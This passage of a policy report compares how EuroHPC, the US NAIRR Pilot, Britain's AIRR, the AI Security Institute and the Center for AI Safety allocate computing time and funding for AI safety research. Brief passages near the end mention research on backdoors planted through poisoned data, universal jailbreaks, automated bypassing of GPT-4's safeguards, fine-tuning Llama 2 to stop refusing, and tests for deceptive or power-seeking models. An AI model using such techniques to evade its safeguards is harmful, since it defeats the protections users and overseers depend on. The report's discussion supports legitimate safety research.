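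According to the 2025 policy presentation, projects that already have EU research funding have priority and pass without further evaluation. But the call refers to expert review of all proposals, so it is not entirely clear how the exemption works. If it works as the presentation describes, EU research grants influence who gets computing time more directly than NSF grants did under XSEDE, where a committee still examined the computing plan.

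The industrial modes belong to the AI Factories, a network of centres that combine supercomputers with technical support for AI developers. Only companies can apply, and access is free for small and medium-sized AI companies, including start-ups. The Playground and Fast Lane modes have no scientific review. Large Scale has two deadlines a month, and a group of industry experts judges applications on innovation and impact.

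As a result, a start-up that sells safety tests for AI models could get 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days. A university team running the same tests would wait up to a month after a deadline, and the deadlines are about two months apart. The company could also get much more time. EuroHPC's GPU nodes average about four GPUs each, so the maximum for AI for Science is roughly 350,000 GPU-hours, about a seventh of the Large Scale maximum.

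The regulation also requires most users to share what they learn, but it exempts small and medium-sized companies that use the time for private innovation. A small company could therefore test a confidential model and withhold the findings, which may be necessary if they would help people misuse the model. A university team would have less freedom to do this.

### Trustworthy AI in the rules and in the calls

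The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) added an "AI factory pillar for trustworthy and ethical AI" to EuroHPC's work. The pillar's listed activities include buying AI supercomputers, upgrading existing ones and giving people access to them. All of these would help a company build an ordinary AI product as much as they would help a researcher find dangerous behaviour in one.

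Of the calls for computing time, AI for Science comes closest to naming safety as a goal. It supports AI applications for science "with a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence", which it lists ahead of machine learning, foundation models and generative AI. It does not define "ethical", and none of its three criteria covers ethics. The call is also meant for research that relies on AI models as part of its workflow, which more naturally describes a biologist who uses AI than a researcher who studies whether the AI can be trusted. A safety team could probably still qualify, since it has to run AI models to test them.

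None of EuroHPC's current calls for computing time appears to name AI safety research as a goal. The clearest references to trustworthy AI are in calls that fund coordination. CORDIS's *International Collaboration on AI Factories and HPC-AI* describes one such call, which invites Europeans to join an international consortium aiming to create "trustworthy and reliable generative AI models" for science. Winners receive a grant to take part in the consortium's work, not computing time.

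In other cases, safety is a condition of access. When the Commission opened Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups, it admitted only companies that met the EU's guidelines for responsible AI, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens access to supercomputers to accelerate AI development*. Such a rule may keep out some careless developers, but it gives no computing time to people who study how AI systems fail.

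EuroHPC will soon have more AI computing time to allocate. It is choosing consortia to build AI gigafactories, much larger computing centres from which it and its member countries will buy time. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets deadlines in December 2026 and February 2027. Reserving part of the new computing time for AI safety should be easier than taking hours from existing users, because no researchers depend on it yet.

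## The NAIRR Pilot's call for safe and trustworthy AI

In January 2024, the US government asked researchers to propose projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and offered them time on its computers. This was the first call of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs with the Department of Energy and other partners. The theme came from the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order also required the NSF to start the pilot, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology.

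The NAIRR Pilot's call is probably the closest precedent for directing public computing time toward AI safety, because trustworthy AI was its main subject. EuroHPC's calls mention ethical AI only in passing.

### What the NSF asked for

The NAIRR Pilot listed five kinds of research:

- testing and evaluating AI systems, and verifying that they work as intended
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
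- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail
- assuring that models fit society's values and obey safety guarantees.

The list was open-ended, and its first two items covered a large part of ordinary machine learning. A team that wanted a better weather model could claim to be making it more reliable. Teams working on health care, the environment, infrastructure, AI education and other subjects could also apply, but the pilot would consider them second.

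Reviewers judged proposals on six criteria: fit with the theme, readiness and likely near-term progress, technical feasibility, need for the computers on offer, the team's experience with advanced computing and data, and the estimate of the resources required. The call assigned no weights to the criteria.

None of the six directly covers the importance of the research question. Reviewers could consider it because applicants had to describe their scientific goal, but INCITE's panels give it far more attention. Of the three questions every programme has to answer, this call covered mission and computing thoroughly and science only lightly. A well-prepared team with a minor research question on the right theme could have done well.

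Proposals could be no longer than three pages. Applicants had to leave out proprietary information, because staff from several computing centres would read them. Teams were supposed to finish within six months, send short updates after one and three months, and write a three-page final report. All results had to be open and publishable, which is awkward for safety researchers who may discover something dangerous.

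These rules resemble those of the COVID-19 consortium, whose applicants already had suitable software. Six months is short for a safety team that must invent a test and then train altered models to try it on. The pilot offered to refer teams with longer plans to other programmes, so it mainly suited researchers whose projects were already under way.

### The first 35 awards

The NSF and the Department of Energy announced 35 projects on 6 May 2024. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 would use machines funded by the NSF, including Delta in Illinois, Frontera and Lonestar in Texas, and Neocortex in Pittsburgh. The other eight would use the department's own systems, including the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge and the AI Testbed at Argonne.

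The announcement gives neither the number of applicants nor the hours awarded. The best indication of demand is a remark that Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the NSF's director, made at the White House launch. According to MeriTalk, he said that reviewers had approved 50 projects but that the pilot lacked the resources to support them all. If the 50 include the 35 winners, about 70 percent of approved projects received time, compared with about 60 percent of meritorious proposals in INCITE's 2026 round.

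The awards were probably small by INCITE's standards. More than half of the 27 projects on NSF machines received time on Delta, according to NCSA, the centre in Illinois that runs it. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants, lists 800 GPUs on Delta, which could provide about 3.5 million GPU-hours in six months. Divided among at least 14 projects, that is at most 250,000 GPU-hours each on average, and the real average was lower because ordinary ACCESS users also shared the machine. Awards of this size are enough for many tests of existing models, but not for retraining one as large as Llama 4 Maverick.

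### What the projects studied

The winners' universities and laboratories published descriptions of many of the projects. The count below uses 11 of these descriptions, and the other 24 projects may divide differently.

Each project counts once, under the property of AI systems it is mainly meant to measure or improve. A project whose main product is a tool or dataset for medicine or science counts as an application, even if its title mentions security or trust.

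| Main subject | Projects | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and robustness | 1 | Tests compressed language models |
| Interpretability | 0 | – |
| Privacy | 2 | Protect patient data; train models without sharing sensitive data |
| Bias | 1 | Looks for bias and extreme views in language models |
| Control of a model's behaviour | 3 | Supervise language models; make image-and-text models follow safety rules; teach robots human preferences |
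| Applications in medicine and science | 4 | Model lakes; speed up simulations; predict water flow on mountains; monitor intensive-care patients |

Three of the 11 projects deal fairly directly with harmful behaviour by general-purpose models. In Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program*, the team describes software modelled on the brain's neural pathways that would supervise a language model's answers much as the prefrontal cortex restrains a person. A team at NYU Tandon aimed to make models that understand both images and text follow safety rules reliably in uses such as self-driving cars. According to Thurston's *Mark Crovella Awarded Project from First-of-its-kind NSF Backed Program*, the third project, led by Crovella at Boston University, examined whether language models are biased against certain groups or tend to spread extreme views.

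A fourth project is a borderline case. Vivek Srikumar at the University of Utah planned to measure how compressing language models to use less memory affects their accuracy, robustness and bias. This could reveal harmful behaviour, but it is mainly a study of compression.

None of the 11 descriptions mentions models that deceive their users, resist correction or help people make weapons, which are among the dangers that most worry many AI safety researchers. Some of the other 24 projects may have covered these dangers, since the Department of Energy lists language model safety and security among the round's subjects. It also mentions projects on mapping permafrost and identifying agricultural pests. Excluding these two and the seven projects in the table that are clearly about something else, at most 26 of the 35 could have addressed harmful behaviour by general-purpose models.

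At least six of the 35 were applications in medicine or science, although the pilot had said it would consider these second. One, by Anuj Karpatne at Virginia Tech (2024), was to build a foundation model for lakes and other waters. Another, from Stanford, was to monitor intensive care patients by video. It also aimed to correct bias in the system's predictions, so it fit the theme better than most.

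Applicants had also adopted the theme's vocabulary. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes "Building Reliable and Secure AI Surrogates for Large-Scale Scientific Applications", a project to replace the slowest parts of scientific simulations with faster AI models. Few people would call this AI safety research, though reliability matters in it. The pilot's reviewers had to interpret a theme that fitted almost any careful use of AI.

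The applications did not necessarily take time from safety projects. The three projects at Argonne, including the one on mountain water, used experimental AI machines from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and SambaNova. Their chips differ from GPUs, so a safety team with software written for GPUs might have been unable to use them. Competition was probably more direct on Delta, which was popular and had the usual Nvidia GPUs.

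Published results are hard to match to the awards. The most likely match is LakeFM, a foundation model that Carey, Hanson and Karpatne trained on real and simulated lake data. It seems to have grown out of the Virginia Tech project. If it did, one of the more visible results of a call for safe AI is a better way to forecast water quality. The safety projects may have produced papers that don't mention the pilot prominently. The required final reports would show more of the results if the NSF released them.

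### Whether a broad theme was a mistake

A narrow theme might have attracted too few good proposals, though the broad one looks wasteful to someone who wanted the time spent on the most dangerous behaviour of advanced models. If the 11 projects were typical of the 50 that reviewers approved, about 14 of the 50 dealt directly with harmful behaviour by general-purpose models. A call limited to that subject would then have filled fewer than half of the 35 places. It might have drawn more specialists than the broad call did, but American universities had few of them in early 2024.

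A broad theme also brings in people with useful skills from other fields. Edward Kim, a co-leader of the Drexel University project, studies a type of AI modelled on the mammalian brain. His colleague Matthew Stamm develops ways to detect forged images and video. They might not have answered a call for research on deceptive AI, but their joint project tried to control what language models do.

The Stanford robotics project, led by Dorsa Sadigh, is similar. Sadigh wanted robots to learn from human feedback what people want them to do and how to do it safely. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) quotes Joey Hejna, a doctoral student on the project, as saying that the work would have been impossible without the GPU hours because the best vision-language models had at least 7 billion parameters. Learning human preferences is also central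 to making language models safe, so methods from robotics could carry over to them.

The broad theme achieved much less if it only gave computing time to work that teams would have done anyway. Stanford HAI describes the robotics proposal as a continuation of earlier work and the intensive-care project as part of a multiyear initiative. The call's rules encouraged proposals that built on existing work. Readiness was the second criterion and teams had six months, so a researcher who wanted to move into AI safety was at a disadvantage against one who could describe existing work in the theme's terms.

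A longer award with less emphasis on readiness would have been better for attracting newcomers, but the NSF would have had to wait longer for results, which would have been difficult for a pilot that still needed permanent funding from Congress. Panchanathan used the launch to thank members of both parties for their efforts to write the resource into law.

### How the priorities changed

The NSF opened the next call on 6 May 2024, the day it announced the first awards. The Department of Energy described it simply as an offer of resources to support AI research. The call added contributions from companies and nonprofits, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and projects could now last 12 months. It remains open until the pilot ends or runs out of resources, according to Granted AI, a grant search service.

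The call's priorities have changed at least once. An earlier list, in Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, has eight cross-disciplinary focus areas and five for particular subjects. Scientific discovery comes first in one group, and research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy comes first in the other. So by then, safety had gone from the main theme to one of 13 focus areas.

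By September 2025, the pilot had reduced the 13 areas to six, as Michael and Middelkoop's guide shows. The first is now to advance AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The others are research automation, sensitive data, AI combined with simulations, open-source tools, and training for students and workers. The word "safety" no longer appears in the list. A more recent summary by Granted AI also lists scientific discovery first.

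Fit with the focus areas is still the first review criterion, so their wording affects who wins. An interpretability team fits the current list about as well as it fitted the 2024 theme. A team that tests whether models deceive people can reasonably present its work as research on trust. But a biologist who uses AI to discover proteins now fits the first priority at least as well as either team.

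The review process has become more useful for AI safety in some ways. At least two reviewers read each three-page proposal, and the pilot holds reviews about once a month instead of once a year. Applicants hear back within three months. Those who only need to try a machine can apply for a start-up award and get an answer within two weeks. Michael and Middelkoop warn that proposals often fail because they do not show scientific merit or earlier peer review, so reviewers seem to give the science more attention than the criteria suggest.

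Researchers can now request access to commercial models as well as computers. In one example from the guide, OpenAI's GPT-4o costs $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $15 per million of output. At those prices, 10,000 safety tests that each used 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost $250. Longer tests, or newer models with higher prices, would cost more, but a large safety evaluation may not need a supercomputer. Research that alters a model or examines its internal calculations still needs the model's weights and suitable GPUs.

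A team that wants to expose faults in a company's model may have to show that company its plans, because a committee with a representative from every provider matches successful proposals to resources. Applicants who request only government resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from private partners, but they then go without the free commercial access. Company contributions are also voluntary and can stop. The guide lists the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as paused.

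### How long the theme lasted

Safety stopped being the pilot's main theme in May 2024, more than eight months before President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so the revocation does not explain the change well. A more likely reason is that the pilot was always meant for AI research in general. It had 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Few of them would have wanted to reserve it for one subject.

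Safety also apparently stayed on the list for several months after the order was revoked. Columbia's page, which gives the older focus areas, links to a training session from April 2025, though the university may have failed to update the list. The newer list dates from September 2025 at the latest. In between, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended building up the permanent resource. This plan probably had more to do with the change of wording than the revocation did.

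On these dates, AI safety was the pilot's main theme for a little over three months and a named priority for 15 to 20 months in total. That is too short for a university to build a research group around. By contrast, the 2004 law that requires competition for the Department of Energy's largest computers has lasted more than two decades, under presidents of both parties. An executive order can start a programme quickly, but a theme that depends on one can disappear before its first doctoral students finish.

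The NSF's pilot has lasted much longer than its original theme of safe and trustworthy AI. It continued under a president with very different views on AI regulation and has now supported more than 800 research projects, of which the first 35 make up about 4 percent. Part of the original purpose has also survived. When the pilot began, one of its four goals was to advance trustworthy AI, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 the NSF described the equivalent goal as advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust". Supporters of AI safety may find it easier to use this existing goal than to bring back the old theme.

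### What the new Operations Center will decide

The pilot is now becoming a permanent programme. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* on 1 September that the NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center. The Texas Advanced Computing Center will help run it. According to the NSF, the Operations Center's work includes providing a single website for applicants, supporting and training users, and coordinating among the owners of computers.

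Before the new center takes over allocation, it must submit a plan for the work that the pilot's teams now do, which includes reviewing requests and dividing the available resources. The NSF's terms give it 12 months to do so. It can propose to keep those teams, introduce new methods, or combine the two. An office at the NSF must approve the plan, and any transfer will then take at least six months. If the 12 months began with the September announcement, the plan is due by September 2027 and the transfer should be complete a year later.

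The center will probably have more influence over how proposals are judged than over which subjects get priority. It could change the application form, the choice of reviewers or the frequency of reviews, but the NSF and its federal partners still control the programme's vision and goals. The center also cannot use the award to fund research projects, buy computers for researchers or run competitions to choose which machines join the programme. An AI safety reserve would therefore need support from federal officials in Washington as well as from the center in San Diego.

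Those officials are likely to put scientific discovery first. Ashley Atkins, the center's deputy director, said the center is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission. The $35 million also pays for staff and services rather than GPUs, so it adds no computing time that the center could give to safety.

The measures of success may matter more than the formal priorities. The center has to propose measures tied to the programme's four goals and update its plan for collecting them six months into the award. The NSF's examples include counts of users, students, patents, start-ups and papers at leading AI conferences, but none measures progress on interpretability, security or trust. The center could therefore look successful without supporting any safety research. It could correct this with little effort by publishing the hours awarded under each goal, which would let outsiders see how much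 time safety-related work receives.

AI safety researchers will also be able to ask for such changes directly, through a user forum that the center must set up. The forum will elect its own chair and board and operate independently of the center. About 900 research teams and educators had used the pilot by September 2026, according to Bruch, and most of them want computing time for other subjects. A small group of safety researchers could still press for practical improvements that would also benefit many other users, such as longer awards or better access to model weights.

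## The UK AI Research Resource and compute funds for AI safety

Britain's counterpart to the NAIRR Pilot is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a small group of public supercomputers for AI. The government has rarely named AI safety as a subject for AIRR's competitions. Instead, it has promised its own safety body, the AI Security Institute, time on the machines without a competition. The institute also runs a fund for outside researchers, and the Center for AI Safety gives some outside researchers free use of its private cluster.

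### AIRR and the Compute Roadmap

Ministers linked AIRR to AI safety from the start. They announced £300 million for its first phase on the opening day of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. This was three times what they had set aside that spring.

AIRR's main machine is Isambard-AI. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, it has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs and has been fully operational since mid-2025. If every GPU ran continuously, the machine would provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. AIRR's other original machine, Dawn at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs.

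The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) committed more than £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 and announced a new way of allocating time on it. The department complained that earlier British programmes had been slow and fragmented, and had focused more on keeping machines busy than on results.

The new principles include backing national priorities, preferring "big bets" to small wins, deciding quickly, and responding to emergencies. Under another, "Inclusivity, but not equality", anyone may apply but the department will not spread the time thinly. HPCWorld's members wanted managers to favour no discipline, an idea the department openly rejected.

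It planned one track for general use, with short projects and simple applications, and another for mission-driven research, with themed calls. Two government bodies would have their own tracks: the AI Security Institute and Sovereign AI, a unit that supports British AI companies.

### Routes onto the machines

The terms below come from *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the *AI open access call* (2026), the *Cloud access call* (2026) and UKRI's AI for Science call. *AI Research Resource* (2025), the government's main AIRR page, gives some of the opening dates.

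| Route | Largest and smallest awards | Who can apply | Application period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations, especially first-time users | Any time |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Small and medium-sized companies | Any time |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 GPU-hours over 6 months | Teams from universities, companies and other UK organisations | November 2025 to 16 January 2026 |
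| AI for Science | 200,000–1 million GPU-hours over 6 months | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 21 November to 21 December 2025 |
| AI open access | 50,000–1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | UK researchers and AI developers in universities, companies and other organisations | June to 17 July 2026 |
| Cloud access | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Small and medium-sized companies | 17 to 24 July 2026 |

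Gateway is meant for learning to use the machines and testing software before applying for a larger award, like XSEDE's startup awards. It is still useful for safety research, since a full Gateway award could cover 20 evaluations of 10,000 three-minute tests each. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, staff assess Gateway and Rapid Access applications promptly as they arrive.

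The larger awards also start sooner than those in the older programmes. Open-access projects could start as early as 24 August 2026, five and a half weeks after the deadline, while INCITE's winners wait about seven and a half months. The government set an even tighter schedule for the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), giving university and public-sector researchers one week to answer 17 questions. Such a short window suits teams that already have a plan, and researchers who are away that week cannot apply.

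The large calls are not always open. By late 2026, *AI Research Resource* listed guidance only for Gateway and Rapid Access, so a university safety team that wanted more than 10,000 GPU-hours would probably have to wait for another call. *AI Research Resource* had also replaced Dawn with Zenith, a Cambridge machine, in its description of AIRR.

### Applicants as reviewers

UKRI sent each AI for Science application to two independent experts in AI, science or supercomputing. For open access, it made applicants review one another's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. Each applicant was given up to five to rate, and UKRI automatically rejected the proposal of anyone who didn't return their reviews on time. It divided the reviewers into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival.

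Because applicants review each other's proposals, UKRI does not have to recruit a large panel like INCITE's. But the subjects named in a call then influence who the reviewers are. In a call about AI for science, applicants in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine would probably judge an AI safety proposal.

Reviewers in both calls used much the same criteria as in the Sovereign AI round: fit with the call's priorities, the project's ambition or its need for the machine, and the applicants' experience with GPUs. They also looked for credible results and considered ethics and responsible research. UKRI describes no separate technical assessment for either call, although evidence of previous GPU use partly serves the same purpose.

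UKRI then put each application in one of three tiers and used a partial lottery. Suppose there is enough computer time for 20 projects of equal size, and reviewers put 12 in the top tier and 32 in the middle tier. The top 12 all win, and the other 32 draw lots for the remaining eight places, so each has a 25 percent chance. If reviewers had put 40 projects in the top tier, half would have won and the middle tier would have received nothing.

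Like EuroHPC's ranking, this suits a team that needs all its hours for one training run, provided the team wins. It also spares reviewers from ranking nearly equal proposals, and it applies only to proposals that have passed a quality threshold.

UKRI and the government department responsible for AIRR make the final decision. They can also pause a project's access to make room for high-priority work or an urgent national need. The planners of the American computing reserve needed a similar right to interrupt other users, and UKRI has written it into the terms of each award.

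Open access had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about 17 percent of what Isambard-AI could provide in a year at full use. This budget was enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. AI for Science had the same budget across both machines.

The department planned to choose about 20 companies for the cloud pilot by scoring applicants on national benefit, impact, the difference AIRR's support would make, and the team's ability to deliver. If far too many companies applied, officials would screen them on national benefit and ability to deliver, then hold a ballot.

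### Where AI safety appears in the calls

The government call that came closest to inviting AI safety research opened in January 2025, before Isambard-AI was finished. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025) asked for pilot projects to run while engineers were still testing the machines. The government was especially interested in its five missions, which included economic growth and the health service. One of the call's three examples of a suitable project was basic AI research "such as in AI safety or novel architectures".

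The computing centres checked whether each pilot was technically feasible, and a panel from the department considered research quality, links to the missions and the range of topics. An AI safety project could therefore be selected without claiming to benefit the health service.

Later calls were different:

| Call | Subjects named | Mention of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest, January 2025 | Foundation models for science, AI systems that do research, basic AI research | Yes, as an example |
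| Sovereign AI launch, June 2025 | Fundamental AI research (especially robots and other embodied AI), biosciences, materials, defence and national security | No |
| Innovator, November 2025 | New algorithms and software, AI-assisted workflows, data, early products | No |
| AI for Science, November 2025 | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies, AI-driven discovery | No |
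| AI open access, June 2026 | The same six areas as AI for Science | No |
| Cloud access, July 2026 | Any AI research and development | No |
| Sovereign AI's offer to start-ups | Computing efficiency, new kinds of model, health, scientific discovery, "trust & assurance", dual-use systems | Indirectly |

Gateway and Rapid Access have no list of priority subjects, so a safety team is on equal terms with everyone else there.

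A safety team could also have applied for most of the larger awards. Research on the internal workings of models is fundamental AI research, and a study of how models might help terrorists concerns national security. For open access, UKRI included new algorithms and software tools in "AI for scientific discovery", and its list of examples was not exhaustive. But fit with the priority areas was the first criterion, so a team studying whether chatbots deceive people would have had to present its work as a contribution to science.

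UKRI says it chose the scientific areas based on existing British strength, fit with wider government strategy and the opportunities for progress through AI. AI safety might meet these criteria, since the Roadmap counts AI security among the country's emerging strengths. UKRI probably left it out because the areas come from a strategy about using AI in science, and officials may regard safety as the AI Security Institute's job.

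Some researchers have nevertheless used AIRR for work close to AI safety. Alam (2025) lists a project on backdoors, hidden faults that an attacker can plant in a model by poisoning its training data. The project examined how easily someone could insert a universal jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safeguards whatever the request. The University of Bristol also describes research on training AI agents to be secure and on how easily others can corrupt them. The machines are clearly suitable for this work, and at least some selectors have been willing to support it.

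Start-ups can also seek computing time from Sovereign AI. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" among its focus areas, which could cover a company that tests AI systems. Staff consider each applicant's strategic importance to the UK, growth plans, technical quality and need for computing. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that companies in the unit's portfolio can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours. The first round has closed. As with EuroHPC's industrial modes, a company that sells safety tests may get computing time more easily than a university group studying the same problem.

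### The AI Security Institute's own share

The AI Security Institute, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is the British government body that researches the dangers of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff. In the Roadmap, the government guaranteed it "dedicated" access to AIRR, and a minister repeated the commitment in a statement to Parliament.

The institute does not have to compete for this time. It and Sovereign AI each decide how to use their own capacity, based on their needs and plans. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected the institute to evaluate large AI models, attack them to find weaknesses, and analyse the risks from the most advanced systems. The department argued that the institute needs to work independently and on a large scale, in a trusted computing environment.

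The idea is older than the Roadmap. In 2023 the government promised its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, priority access to the planned machines. *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides that covers Isambard-AI's design, lists the institute alongside the hosts' shares of the machine and separately from the national allocation schemes. The engineers were therefore already planning for the institute to have its own claim on the machine.

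In the year after the summit, PoliticsHome reported that the institute would also help approve other researchers' projects on Isambard-AI and could examine the code they ran, although the details were undecided. The institute has no such role in UKRI's later calls. With that role, it could block dangerous projects, but applicants might reasonably worry about a government body reading their code.

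The Roadmap's commitment to the institute does not specify a number of GPU-hours or a percentage of the machines. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, noted the commitment and said that "more detail is needed". One percent of Isambard-AI is about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, so a 5 percent share would exceed the largest open-access award, while a 0.1 percent share would be smaller than the smallest.

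With a standing share, the institute can start testing a new model without waiting for a call for proposals. It can run many small, unrelated evaluations, which INCITE would discourage as an umbrella proposal. It can also avoid showing sensitive test questions to outside reviewers, some of whom may work for competing companies.

However, no outside panel compares the institute's plans with the projects that lose time because of them. ALCC's managers also choose work for their own department, but they read reviews by outside scientists first, and the department publishes descriptions of the winning projects. The institute could reduce this problem by reporting how many hours it used and for what general purposes, without revealing the tests.

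The share also depends on the government's continued support. The Roadmap is a policy paper from the Starmer government, which ended in 2026, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now helps to run AIRR. No law appears to protect the institute's time the way the 2004 Act protects competition for the largest American machines.

UKRI has shown a more open way to reserve time. According to its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, UKRI will set aside up to 6 million GPU-hours for a group of research fellows over three years, starting in October 2026. Each fellow is initially entitled to 500,000 GPU-hours, which implies 12 fellows. Managers can move hours between fellows when one needs less than another, and they can take back time left unused for long periods.

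The fellows win their places through a research competition, and UKRI does not make them pass a second merit review for computing time. It could do the same for a group of AI safety fellows. Researchers outside government would then have a known amount of computing time for three years, and experts would still have judged their work.

### The Alignment Project

Most safety researchers do not work for the AI Security Institute and cannot use its share directly. The institute supports some of them through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. The fund pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control.

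Universities, companies, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks. Winners received grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute could add credits for cloud computing and access to commercial models, as well as advice from its own researchers. It tailored each package to the project and to the team's organisation and technical needs.

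AIRR provides no money for research, and its projects must take place in the UK, so its computing hours would have been of little use to most foreign teams. Cloud credits can go to teams almost anywhere, but the fund has to find money or a donor for every credit, while the government has already paid for Isambard-AI.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes two rounds of review. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, and the institute judged its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical value, and whether the team could do the work with the resources it requested. The timetable allowed one week for this. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to improve their proposals with the help of a research sponsor, an expert the institute assigned to them.

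A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and each organisation paying into the fund could also score them by its own criteria. ALCC applicants also need a sponsor, in the Department of Energy, but must find one themselves. Assigning sponsors is easier for newcomers and gives applicants with a good idea but a poor research plan a second chance.

The fund attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and supported 60, which was nearly 60 percent of the shortlist and about 7 percent of all applications. By comparison, 46 percent of INCITE's new proposals succeeded in 2026.

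These figures weaken the worry that a programme limited to AI safety would have too few applicants, but they do not remove it, because the fund offered money as well as computing and accepted proposals from around the world. The institute has also not published how many of the rejected proposals deserved support. INCITE's figure of about 125 meritorious proposals is much more useful for estimating how much extra computing time a government could use well.

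The winning projects need very different amounts of computing. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new method of training AI models that they hope will make the results more predictable, and they plan to try it at a meaningful scale. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using economic theory to study rules and incentives for AI systems. Theorists like them mainly need time and salaries, so a programme that awarded only GPU-hours would have been of little use to them.

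The Alignment Project kept several features of merit review from the supercomputing programmes, including published criteria, expert reviewers and milestone-based payments. It dropped the separate technical assessment and the restriction to one country's machines. Because the institute usually pays monthly after the work is done, a small team without savings may struggle more than it would with an ordinary allocation, which requires no money upfront.

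The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million as more partners joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also partners. Partners may score the proposals, which could discourage a team that wants to expose faults in one of their products.

The Alignment Project is now closed to applications. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it expected to open another round that summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it plans other academic grants. It says some of its other funding schemes can provide computing case by case. A researcher who narrowly missed an award in 2025 therefore has no obvious next round to enter.

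### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers free time on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which could provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year at full use. A single award of the maximum size in AIRR's open-access call would equal more than 60 percent of that, even before accounting for Isambard-AI's newer chips.

CAIS's own staff approve each project, and they ban capabilities work even if it also makes models safer. For example, a team that improved a model's reasoning and found that it gave fewer harmful answers would not qualify. Users who work on anything outside their approved project can lose access.

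The supercomputing programmes award a fixed number of hours. According to CAIS, researchers with an approved project on its cluster can use as many GPUs and GPU-hours as they can get. They apply for one or two periods of about four months, which end soon after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. If they apply for more time, staff consider the new proposal and what the team has produced so far.

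Scheduling software shares out the GPUs from day to day. It favours small jobs, jobs that have waited a long time, and groups that have used less than others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Jobs must finish within 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run.

No committee has to predict how many hours a project needs or cut awards to fit the machine. When demand is too high, everyone waits longer. This suits researchers who run many short tests and often change their plans after seeing the results. It is much worse for a team that needs 100 GPUs for a month, because the team would need special permission and might find the cluster full before a conference deadline.

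CAIS also keeps the weights of popular open models on the cluster so that each team doesn't have to download them. Users can request other models and usually get an answer within a day. A national computing centre could do the same cheaply.

The cluster has supported several dozen papers. In one, researchers automatically bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another team spent a few hundred dollars on further training to cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1 percent. Other researchers tested whether AI systems behave deceptively or seek power in complex situations. This research is much closer to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers than most of the NAIRR Pilot's first projects were.

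CAIS chose which papers to feature, and some of the teams might have found GPUs elsewhere. Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, for example, co-wrote one of the papers, and their robotics project at Stanford also won time from the NAIRR Pilot. Still, the list is good evidence that 256 GPUs can support a lot of relevant research when they are dedicated to it.

Access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster has become difficult to get. *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* described the form as primarily for professors because capacity was limited, and CAIS had stopped accepting applications. It has since reopened the cluster to new outside applicants, but only those with an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

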